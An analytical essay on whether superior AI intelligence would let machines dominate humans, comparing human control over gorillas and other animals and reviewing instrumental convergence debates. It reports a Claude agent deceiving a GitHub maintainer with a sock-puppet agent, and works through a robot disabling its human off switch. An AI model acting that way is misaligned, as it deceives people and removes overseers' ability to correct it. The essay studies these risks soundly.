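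The emus won several encounters and destroyed a good deal of farmers' wheat, so people don't always get their way in conflicts over land, at least not quickly or without losses. But emus never had any influence over whether people stayed in Australia, while Australians protected emus by law, reclassified them as vermin in 1922, and later protected them again. There are now at least 600,000 emus, in large part because people stopped wanting to kill them.

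### Whether general intelligence lasts

Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant now but doubts that general intelligence has proved to be a successful biological strategy. The paper measures success mainly by how long a lineage survives, because this standard doesn't favour the things humans are good at. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives, which have nothing resembling general intelligence, have existed for more than 450 million.

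Klotz then treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 percent of species. Survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards, when they spread into the niches that the dinosaurs had left. Klotz also cites research in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Larger-brained birds, by contrast, die less often in the wild. A big brain could thus help an individual survive while making its species more vulnerable to extinction.

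The final argument is that general intelligence creates its own dangers. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz calls this the existential risk paradox and argues that no other survival strategy threatens the species that uses it.

Some of these comparisons are unfair. Cyanobacteria, sharks and horseshoe crabs are whole groups of species, many of which died out, while *Homo sapiens* is a single young species. Mammals as a group have lasted over 200 million years. Klotz acknowledges a related problem, survivorship bias: we notice only the simple lineages that happened to last. The extinctions are also weak evidence about human-level intelligence, because no species that went through them had it. No species alive 66 million years ago could have predicted the asteroid impact or stored food for the winter that followed.

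Even if Klotz is right, the argument concerns how long human dominance lasts, not whether it exists. A nuclear war that ended humanity could well end the mountain gorillas too, and they would have had no say in it. Step 1 therefore holds, provided it refers to present control over large animals. Step 2 has to explain how humans got that control.

### Explanations from individual intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that humans live by outwitting other organisms. A hunter can invent a snare, a poison or a plan for driving a herd over a cliff within one lifetime, while prey can only evolve defences over many generations. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* explains the term "cognitive niche" as the idea that humans adapt to a wider range of environments than other animals mainly by thinking. On this view, the solutions a large brain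 improvises have more than made up for the energy it uses.

Pinker thought intelligence evolved together with language and cooperation. Knowledge is unusual in that someone can give it away and still have it, so an animal that knows useful things gains from having language and partners to trade with. Language and cooperation in turn make it more worthwhile to know things. But it was reasoning about cause and effect that gave people something worth sharing.

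In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi proposed a simpler cause. They argued that evolution gradually increased how much information the human mind can process and share between memory, attention and learning. Many other theories credit humans with a special faculty, such as a language instinct or a talent for reading other minds, but they argued that the evidence for such faculties could also reflect this general difference in capacity.

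A difference of degree could still produce a difference in kind. Suppose one animal can hold two items in mind and another can hold three. The first can learn that A outranks B and that B outranks C, but it can't consider all three together and infer that A outranks C. The second can, so it can work out a whole hierarchy without watching every pair fight. One extra place in memory has given it an apparently new ability, logical inference.

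This is the account most favourable to step 2. If one general capacity underlies language, toolmaking and social skill, a list of those skills only describes what the capacity produced. But a theory of how human minds differ from chimpanzee minds does not by itself explain why humans control forests, and many anthropologists think individual minds explain little of that control.

### Explanations from cumulative culture

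Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in *The cultural niche* (2011) that this is what lets humans live almost everywhere. One of their examples is Sir John Franklin's 1845 British expedition in search of the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped its ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died. The area was rich in game, and Inuit had lived there for centuries. Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit and had about two years to work out how to live there, but they lacked the local knowledge of how to hunt seals and make suitable clothing.

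Such knowledge can be far better than anything its users could have devised themselves. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that a population of people with fairly weak individual intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over many generations, outdoes any single genius. Even dinner forks and paper clips went through a series of worse versions first. The paper also cites Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by long soaking and toasting. A clever cook might notice that a shorter method removes the bitterness and conclude that the remaining steps are a waste of time. But the cyanide left behind is too weak to taste and does serious harm over the years, so following tradition is safer in this case than reasoning for oneself.

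A society can also lose cultural knowledge while its members' brains stay the same. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum discussion, one participant recounts Henrich's cases of isolated societies that fell below a certain size and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. If individual intelligence were the main source of these abilities, someone in those societies should have reinvented what was lost.

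In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues studied the roots of culture by giving 16 tasks to 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to pop open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children tended to copy the method, while the apes tended to bite or smash the tube.

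Children and chimpanzees each succeeded on about 68 percent of the physical trials, and orangutans on 59 percent. Children succeeded on 74 percent of the social trials, and the two ape species on between 33 and 36 percent. If humans just had more general ability from birth, the children should have led in both areas. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills for taking part in culture, and that these skills appear early and later help children master everything else.

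The experiment has weaknesses as a test of that conclusion. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the children were dealing with their own species, while the apes had to interpret human behavior. The children's equal score on physical tasks also shows only that they had no lead yet. Children of two and a half have most of their mental growth ahead, and an ordinary adult human understands the physical world better than any adult chimpanzee. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory also suggests that the social tasks may demand more memory and attention than they seem to. The results count against a general human advantage at that age, but they can't show whether the later advantage comes from culture, brain growth or both.

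### Explanations from cooperation

Other explanations start with cooperation. Tomasello has argued that humans are unusual in forming joint goals, in which each partner knows that "we" are trying to do something and adjusts to the other's part. Chimpanzees hunt in groups, but in Tomasello's view each mostly pursues its own chance of a catch. Joint goals let partners divide up a task, and shared rules eventually let people who have never met do the same.

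In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose that human social life came before culture, and that teaching, accurate copying and innovation evolved as adaptations to it. Hunter-gatherers divide their labour, live alongside people who aren't relatives, and move often between camps, so a technique invented in one camp can reach many others and combine with what people there already know.

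Human cooperation is powerful because people can reorganise it to suit a problem, which takes intelligence, and can remember which arrangements worked, which takes culture. Western Australians, for example, tried to control emus by offering a bounty on them. Ants also cooperate, in colonies of up to millions, but they are limited because they can't agree on a new way to live. One participant in the forum discussion suspects that ants could have become dominant if they had bigger brains.

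### The late arrival of dominance

Any explanation of human dominance has to account for how long it took. Humans have been anatomically modern for most of the past 300,000 years, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion, the writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that cultural evolution, rather than a rise in innate intelligence, then made them more powerful.

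This understates what early humans did. Bar-On and colleagues note that human activity contributed to the extinction of around half of the large land mammal species, beginning about 50,000 years ago. Hunter-gatherers had by then spread far beyond Africa, which chimpanzees never left. But for about 250,000 years before that, or five-sixths of the species' history, humans showed little sign of dominance. If brains changed little over that time, intelligence alone can't explain why humans dominate now and did not then.

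Intelligence could still have been the underlying cause all along. Suppose a people with constant intelligence doubled its stock of useful techniques every 20,000 years. Starting with one technique, it would have 32 after 100,000 years and 32,768 after 300,000. Half of the final stock would have appeared in the last 20,000 years, so an observer might think something about the people had suddenly changed. Real history was much less regular, and larger populations and a steadier climate probably helped. Still, if new techniques build on earlier ones, we should expect a late and rapid rise.

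The explanation for human dominance depends on the comparison. Humans have more power today than they had 200,000 years ago mostly because of culture and population growth, since those are what changed. Inherited differences also help explain why humans came to control the fate of chimpanzees and not the other way round, because chimpanzees have had just as much time to develop culture and grow in number.

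### Elephants, leopards and a sample of one

Intelligence doesn't seem to bring dominance in other cases, which makes step 2 less convincing. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't obviously dominated them. Elephants and moths hardly compete, so the pair is a weak test. A better test, from the forum discussion, is chimpanzees and leopards, which share forests. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent, yet leopards kill them, and chimpanzees neither wipe out leopards nor reshape the forest to keep them away. The person who started the discussion knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it.

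One reason may be that fighting is too dangerous. A participant cites the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists use to explain why animals often settle for limited conflict. Hawks fight over a resource and doves back down. Suppose the resource is worth 2 and a serious injury subtracts 4. Two hawks each get −1 on average, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and leaves it nothing. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk can expect 2 − 3*p* and a dove 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one half, so neither type drives out the other. Cleverness can be a handicap in such games, because a player that obviously will not back down can force a more thoughtful one to give way.

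Humans escaped this pattern, perhaps because they could kill from a distance at little risk to themselves. Another participant suggests that intelligence becomes far more useful past a certain threshold, the ability to make better weapons than other animals have. Others would put the threshold at food storage, shelter or the accumulation of knowledge. All these suggestions fit the evidence, because humans are the only surviving species to have crossed any of these thresholds, and they have crossed all of them.

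Neanderthals are the nearest thing to a second case. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they made tools and used fire, but they died out around 40,000 years ago after modern humans spread into their territory. Researchers disagree about whether modern humans thought better, had larger and better-connected groups, or were luckier. If group size decided the outcome, the two species were similarly intelligent and modern humans survived because they had more people to learn from.

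The animal evidence therefore supports only the claim that dominance becomes possible at some level of intelligence and under the right conditions. It doesn't support the stronger claim that, as a rule, a somewhat more intelligent species dominates a somewhat less intelligent one.

### Whether culture is a rival to general intelligence

Roald Amundsen's survival on King William Island suggests that intelligence matters as well as culture, although Franklin's expedition seems to show that only culture does. Amundsen, a Norwegian explorer, spent two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the local Inuit and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds. He had not grown up in their culture, but he acquired a useful part of it in two years, as an adult, with a brain like those of Franklin's men, who had starved there.

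A chimpanzee could not have done this. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much like a child. Viki learned to copy some household tasks but only about four spoken words. A chimpanzee's throat makes speech an unfair test, but chimpanzees that learned sign language didn't go on to build up a technology of their own either. Viki lacked a human brain and Franklin's men lacked the right culture, and having only one of the two was not enough.

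Cumulative culture also requires a particular kind of learner. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* addresses why baboons don't have it. If everyone copied only the most common arrowhead, a better one would never spread. But people also copy whoever is successful or admired, so improvements can catch on. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* emphasizes populations, but it also gives individual learning and creativity a key role in producing the variants that others copy.

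So culture is an alternative to individual genius as an explanation of human dominance, but not to general intelligence. Learning from other people is one way to use general intelligence, and culture is what general intelligence produces when many people have it, stay in contact and have enough time. A solitary human with the same brain would be a fairly weak ape, so step 2 should be that humans dominate because large numbers of general learners share and keep what they find out.

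Herrmann and colleagues' results are also consistent with an explanation that fits step 2 less well. The decisive change might have been a particular skill, accurate copying, which evolution could have improved without making individuals much better at solving problems alone. Copying is a narrow mechanism, but people can use it to learn almost anything, from seal hunting to algebra. In that case, a small set of skills would have started the process, and broad problem-solving ability would be partly its result. The evidence therefore doesn't justify the claim in step 2 that no particular set of skills explains human dominance. Copying alone can't produce the first snare or the first kayak, though, so someone still had to solve a new problem before others could copy the solution.

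## Whether the comparison between species carries over to machines

Step 3 is the claim that what explains dominance between species would also explain dominance between machines and humans. It is an argument from analogy, in which two cases are alike in some known ways and so are probably alike in another.

Similarity in some respects is weak evidence of similarity in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of swans and line segments. Having the same colour is logically much like having the same length, but nobody should expect lines of equal length to gather in groups because swans of the same colour do. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore sets two conditions for a good analogy. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the predicted feature, and the new case must have no critical difference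 that would break this connection. Physicists once made good progress by treating heat as a fluid, but they later found that heat, unlike the fluid in a flow, is not conserved.

Step 3 compares humans and gorillas with machines and humans, because each pair would have a gap in general intelligence. A difference between gorillas' situation and ours matters if it would stop more intelligent machines from using their intelligence to gain control, or if it gives us a defence that gorillas never had.

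### A single case

Aristotle divided an argument from example into two inferences, one from the example to a general rule and one from the rule to a new case. The first inference is weak here because humans are the only clear example of a species whose intelligence brought dominance. Carlsmith adds mice to the earlier counterexamples of moths and leopards. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees.

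One case can be enough to support a comparison if we know how it works. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the moon had mountains. He had only the Earth to compare it with, but he knew why sunlight reaches a peak before the valley below. We also know roughly how humans control gorillas. People clear forest with tools that gorillas can neither make nor disable, and gorillas can't organise a response. We don't know whether machines could do anything equivalent against people, who can make tools and organise.

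AI Impacts quotes a later essay in which Carlsmith writes that chimpanzees "should be careful about inventing humans" and calls this an intuition pump. A single case supports caution better than it supports a forecast, which needs much more evidence.

### Evolved species and designed machines

Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but humans will control much of the process that builds and empowers machines. Russell acknowledges this difference when he writes that the gorillas' ancestors created the human lineage "accidentally, to be sure" (quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024).

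In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the breeding of domestic animals. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection: they vary, some variants spread more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems that seek power. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions, but people decided which dogs would breed and mostly chose friendly ones. They add that developers can redesign a system wholesale or borrow a rival's idea, neither of which happens much in blind evolution.

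Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry object that breeders select animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers, they argue, select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes this objection and answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are narrow, and getting better at chess gave them no ability that would help them evade people. The example is what step 6 would lead us to expect, and it does not show what happens when developers select for general intelligence. Since no breeder has tried to produce a dog more intelligent than its owner, animal breeding does not show this either.

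Boudry also thinks developers' selection for good behaviour is working, but there is some evidence against this. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a case that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a lecture. A Claude agent given a challenge in a safety evaluation posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the change was reasonable. Boudry attributes much apparent deception in language models to their tendency to continue the kind of story they find themselves in. He may be right, but a maintainer who believes the fake user is still deceived. The incident shows that selecting for honesty doesn't always produce it, though one case can't show how reliable selection could become.

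Even perfect selection for friendliness would not weaken step 5, because a friendly machine could still be in a position to dominate, just as a well-bred mastiff could kill its owner but doesn't. People would have to use their control over design to limit what the machines can do or access in order to keep them from reaching that position. Gorillas never had this option, which is a real difference between the two cases, but the option protects people only if they use it.

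Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Boudry expects that a long arms race would then follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. A footnote gives one exception, the large animals that humans drove to extinction. That is awkward for his argument because it is the case in which one side was much more intelligent than the other. Boudry answers that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. Humans would then depend on the domesticated AIs for their defence, and those AIs would have to be both capable and loyal.

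### Trading with ants

Gorillas also couldn't negotiate. In reply to the claim that advanced AI wouldn't trade with humans because "we don't trade with ants", Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes or chasing other insects off crops. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a million ants could move about 70 grams a day, and Grace guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams. The ants would eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 as sugar, or perhaps $5 with enough extra to tempt them away from foraging. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

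In Grace's view, what prevents this trade is the lack of a common language. People have no way to explain a job or offer a price to an ant, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Machines can communicate with us, so this obstacle would not arise. Even if a machine had concepts beyond human understanding, a simple message such as "go over there and we won't kill you" would save both sides trouble.

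Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, while humans may eventually have nothing to offer that machines can't do better. But anyone who can understand a request is rarely completely useless, because they can at least get out of the way when asked.

This is a good objection to the idea that more powerful machines would have no reason to deal with us, but a weaker one to step 3. If ants left a house in return for honey and their lives, they would be trading, but people would have set the terms and the ants would still be subordinate. Human history has many similar cases. European colonists could talk to the peoples whose land they wanted and signed treaties with them, but broke many of the treaties once they were strong enough.

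Law has the same limitation, since it protects a weaker party only if somebody enforces it. Unlike the gorillas' ancestors, however, people can make laws while they still have the power to enforce them. They could decide now what machines may own, which systems machines may run, and who must be able to switch the machines off.

### Machines that inherit human culture

The cultural explanation of human dominance at first seems to count against step 3. If people owe their power to knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, a clever machine without that history should be as helpless as Franklin's men in the Arctic. Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

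But a new AI model starts with human culture, because its training data gives it more of humanity's recorded knowledge than any person could read in a lifetime. Machines may also be better than people at passing knowledge on, since a digital file can go through 20 million copies without losing anything. Human teaching is less reliable. Suppose each generation teaches a difficult craft correctly 90 percent of the time. The chance that the craft survives 20 generations in one line of teachers and pupils is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent. With 30 separate lines, the chance that at least one keeps it rises to 98 percent, which helps to explain why small, isolated societies lose skills that large ones retain.

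Machines can also gain an advantage in numbers, because it takes decades to raise and train a thousand engineers, while a company with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a model on the day training ends. Carlsmith adds that computers can send signals about a million times faster than nerves do, and that artificial systems can share information much more easily than brains can. Machines with these advantages could form groups of their own, so it is not very reassuring that humans act through companies and states rather than as individuals. Carlsmith observes that human organisations still depend on human abilities and values in ways that groups of machines would not.

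Machines could have all the ingredients of cumulative culture. If cumulative culture made humans dominant, this supports step 3 but changes its prediction, because the machines' advantage would come partly from copying and sharing and only partly from each machine's intelligence.

This support has limits. Much useful knowledge, including a good deal of what craftsmen and nurses know, isn't written down. Hunter-gatherers gained by combining the ideas of camps that had learned different things, but a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots. What one copy learns in use also doesn't automatically reach the others. Current models store most of it in notes, so someone has to pass the notes on or train a new model.

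Humans can also learn from machines in a way that gorillas can't learn from humans. Chess grandmasters study the games of chess programs, and mathematicians can read a proof that an AI found. As long as people can understand machines' discoveries, they gain from the machines' culture too, although they would have to absorb it as fast as the machines produced it.

### What happened to other animals

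Some writers expect humans to fare worse the further machines surpass them. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that superintelligent beings may be more indifferent to humans the wider the gap in intelligence. Its example is pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they wish to enslave them. If the size of the gap determined how a species fares, gorillas should do best under human dominance and ants worst.

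| Animal | Gap with humans | What people want from it | Conflict with people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas | Smallest here | Tourism, conservation | Forest, though parks protect it | Rare but increasing |
| Grauer's gorillas | The same | Conservation | Mining, farming, war | Down about 60 percent in 20 years |
| Dogs | Larger | Company, work | Little | Very numerous, many well treated |
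| Pigs | Similar to dogs | Meat | Little | Very numerous, many in cages |
| Rats | Larger than for apes | Little, outside laboratories | Food, disease | Numerous despite poison and traps |
| Ants | Largest here | Little | Mostly in houses and fields | Flourishing in most places |

The two kinds of gorilla make the clearest comparison because they belong to one species and have the same intelligence gap with humans. One has grown in number because it has guards and paying visitors, while the other has declined because it lives among mines and armed groups. Pigs are probably about as intelligent as dogs, and people breed both in huge numbers, but for different purposes. The intelligence gap therefore doesn't explain how many animals there are or how well they live. Their usefulness to people, competition for land and human concern explain much more.

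The gap in intelligence also doesn't predict how completely people control an animal. Humans have far more power over gorillas than over ants, although ants are much less intelligent. Gorillas are large, need a lot of land and have few young, while ants are tiny, breed quickly and live almost everywhere. Like gorillas, humans are large and slow to breed, but there are more than eight billion of them and they live on every continent.

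The comparison is consistent with the basic claim about dominance, since every animal in the table is less intelligent than humans and none controls what happens to us. But it suggests that superior intelligence at most lets one party decide what happens to another, and that other factors determine what it decides. If machines became more capable than humans, it would matter whether they needed human work, whether they wanted the same land and electricity as us, and whether they cared about people.

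A species that is useful to another can stop being useful. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work. Owners bred fewer of the animals because they needed fewer, not because they had turned against them. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children, so their numbers would not fall in the same way, but a population that others keep only for its work is in a precarious position.

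### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, puts most of his hope in AI caring about people. According to Fortune (2025), he called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In a November 2026 lecture reported by Field, he said more cautiously that there are "not many examples" of this in nature. He compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

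Hinton proposes that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it wants to protect people, instead of trying to keep it submissive. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying "you can't fire your mother" to explain why he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants.

The mother and baby are one example of a less capable party influencing a more capable one, but there are others. Patients direct doctors who know far more medicine than they do, and shareholders can dismiss managers who are cleverer than they are. The gaps in these cases are smaller, and the law supports the weaker party. At the other extreme, the rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it can make a dog bite.

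The claim that a baby controls its mother is also doubtful. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and who may hold it. In the terms of the gorilla problem, the baby has neither supremacy nor autonomy. The case therefore shows that subordination can be good for the subordinate party, as Butler thought in 1863, but not that the less intelligent party can avoid it. Babies also grow up and take over their own affairs, which humanity might never do under AI mothers.

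As an analogy, the proposal has trouble meeting Bartha's first condition. Mothers care for babies because evolution favoured parents whose offspring survived, and gave them hormones and a strong response to crying. A machine has none of this, so its care would have to come from training. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton did not know how to achieve this technically. He has also questioned whether such care would last in a system that can rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

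*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested part of the idea in a tiny simulated world. A "mother" network trains a "child" network and then leaves. People in this world become thirsty, and the child must bring a person water within two steps of a request, although it earns a reward for doing its own task instead. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the acceptable choice is to replace the water immediately, because doing its own task first would harm nobody right away but would leave too little time to help safely.

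The child learns to rate each action's acceptability from 0 to 1, taking later consequences into account, and a veto blocks any action rated below one half if a better one exists. Balogh explains that the veto works better than multiplying an action's reward by its rating, because a large enough reward can outweigh a low rating. Suppose helping has a reward of 3 and a rating of 1, while the child's own task has a rating of 0.2. Under multiplication, a task reward of 10 gives a score of 2, so the child helps. A task reward of 100 gives a score of 20, so the child does the task and the person goes thirsty. The veto blocks the task however large its reward. In a combined test of this world and a second one about harmful speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

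The result supports Hinton's view that care and ability are separable, at least in a world with 27 kinds of situation. It doesn't show whether a machine would choose to keep its care, because the child in Balogh's experiment can't remove the veto or the rule that protects its ratings from later training. Balogh has no general result about what the child would do if it could remove them. The experiment also didn't test the situation that worries Hinton, in which the child is more capable than its mother.

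TechCentral.ie calls the maternal metaphor sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. That is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but the proposal needs only a reliable carer, who could just as well be a father or a nurse. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses the roles, making humans the parents, who gradually give AI more autonomy as it develops. Good parents often do end up with children who look after them, but evolution has already given those children a capacity for affection. Developers would have to create that capacity in AI as well as nurture it.

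### A picture or a mechanism

The writer Mike Brock thinks people who compare AI with a dominant species leave out most of the argument. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), he complains that podcast guests ask listeners to imagine being the gorilla before anyone has established what intelligence means. The comparison offers "a picture of helplessness" but doesn't identify which abilities would make humans helpless beside a machine. Brock thinks an argument would have to say what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Instead, he thinks, people assume that a machine that is better at a task is smarter in general, and that a smarter machine can pursue a future of its own choosing.

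This criticism is fair to the short version of the argument but less fair to longer versions such as Carlsmith's, because readers can dispute each of his six premises without deciding how well the comparison with gorillas holds.

Anyone who argues that machines with superior intelligence would threaten human dominance has to identify the abilities that matter, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems or persuading people. They then have to explain how a machine could use those abilities to affect the world, through bank accounts, laboratories, robots or people who follow its advice. People who notice what is happening can cut the power, change passwords, pass laws and build other machines, so they also have to explain why these measures would fail and why the machine's advantage would last.

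The emu campaign of 1932 shows why such details matter. Anyone reasoning only from the gap in intelligence would have expected the soldiers to win quickly, but they did not.

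## What must be added to intelligence before it gives power

A machine with far more general intelligence than any human could run in a locked room on a computer with no network connection, answering written questions and doing nothing else. It would meet the condition in step 4, but its choices wouldn't yet determine anyone's fate. To do that, it would also need freedom to act and resources, such as money, computers, factories or human helpers. People would have reason to fear how it used that freedom and those resources only if its goals conflicted with their own.

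Step 5, the claim that more intelligent machines would be in a position to dominate humans, is false for the machine in the locked room unless it can use its intelligence to get out. Anyone who defends step 5 therefore has to explain how a machine could use its intelligence to gain freedom and resources. If they also claim that machines would dominate humans, they have to explain why machines would try.

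### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They suggested that people confuse intelligence with that drive because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors rise within their groups. Natural selection also gave animals an instinct to survive. AI systems did not evolve, so in LeCun and Zador's view, the intelligence of these systems can serve whatever goals people set.

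LeCun and Zador draw some of their evidence from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and LeCun and Zador point to testosterone. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his similar complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

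This is a good reason not to expect intelligence alone to produce a craving for power. But people came to control gorillas without craving power over them. Those who took the land of Grauer's gorillas mostly wanted minerals, farms or military advantage. A machine's other goals could likewise lead it to take control of things people need.

### Why many goals might favour gaining power

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed this reply, and Häggström (2021) restates it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve the final one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, whatever its final goal, a sufficiently intelligent agent would probably adopt certain instrumental goals, including staying in existence, improving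 itself, acquiring resources and keeping its final goal unchanged. On this account, a machine could seek power because it plans well, even if it had no instinct to do so.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange in which Russell defended a simple version of the instrumental convergence argument against LeCun and Zador. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human stops the robot is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button however small *p* is. Russell pointed out that the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this.

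Zador objected that killing people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If *r* is the chance that someone stops the robot after it presses the button, pressing is worth 1 − *r*, and the robot presses only when *r* is less than *p*. A household robot would face a high *r*, but *r* falls as a machine gets better at foreseeing and resisting what people do, so the risk of retaliation protects people more against weak machines than against strong ones. Zador added that an omnipotent robot could spare everyone by putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he wants to avoid a machine nobody can switch off. People would be subordinate to such a machine even if it never hurt them.

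LeCun's main answer was that nobody would be stupid enough to build the robot without safeguards. If harming a human carries a penalty of *k*, pressing the button is worth 1 − *k*, so the robot won't press it if *k* is greater than *p*. But this penalty would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door, and Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that designers could not add every such caveat to the objective.

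LeCun also observed that the robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. The same applies to other tasks with a definite end, though that end can be hard to define. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a sceptical review of Bostrom's book, recounts Bostrom's case of a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them and then uses up the universe's resources checking its count. Telling it to stop at 99 percent certainty would remove that reason to continue.

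Another of LeCun's defences was a second machine, built only to neutralise the first. He said it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. If he is right about that, a specialised machine might also beat humans, which would count against step 6.

The two sides drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun, who worked there, argued that people can correct a bad objective when problems appear, since the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that Facebook had still given the wrong objective to a system that was not very clever but reached billions of people. Both were right, but the company could correct its mistake because the software did nothing to prevent the correction. According to the thesis, a machine able to plan around its operators would have a reason to prevent it.

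Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suspected that LeCun and Zador disagreed with Russell partly over how much risk to accept. He suggested that a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of eight million lives.

### Objections to convergent goals

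Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects that the thesis treats AI too much like an evolved organism, whereas a properly designed system has conditional goals under outside control. The thesis does not depend on the comparison with organisms, since Russell's robot did not evolve. The point about conditional goals is more promising. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee unless someone tells it to stop does not fail by stopping when told, so it has less reason to resist. Designers would still have to make sure that the robot gained nothing by avoiding the order, for instance by leaving the room before anyone could give it.

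In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis by using decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires and keep more options open. He did not find a tendency towards the other behaviours on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

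Suppose an agent is equally likely to prefer any of 100 outcomes. Shutdown leads to one of them, and staying on lets the agent choose among the other 99. There is then a 99% chance that the agent prefers to stay on, because staying on gives it more options. But the example doesn't show that the agent would want money or control over people, and the 99% figure depends on how finely we divide the outcomes.

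Developers do not choose their systems' goals at random. Companies want systems that earn profits, make discoveries and win contests, and money and computing power help with all of these. Resource-seeking may therefore be more common among useful machines than among Gallow's agents, whose goals are random. But developers can also train for restraint, which random selection would seldom produce.

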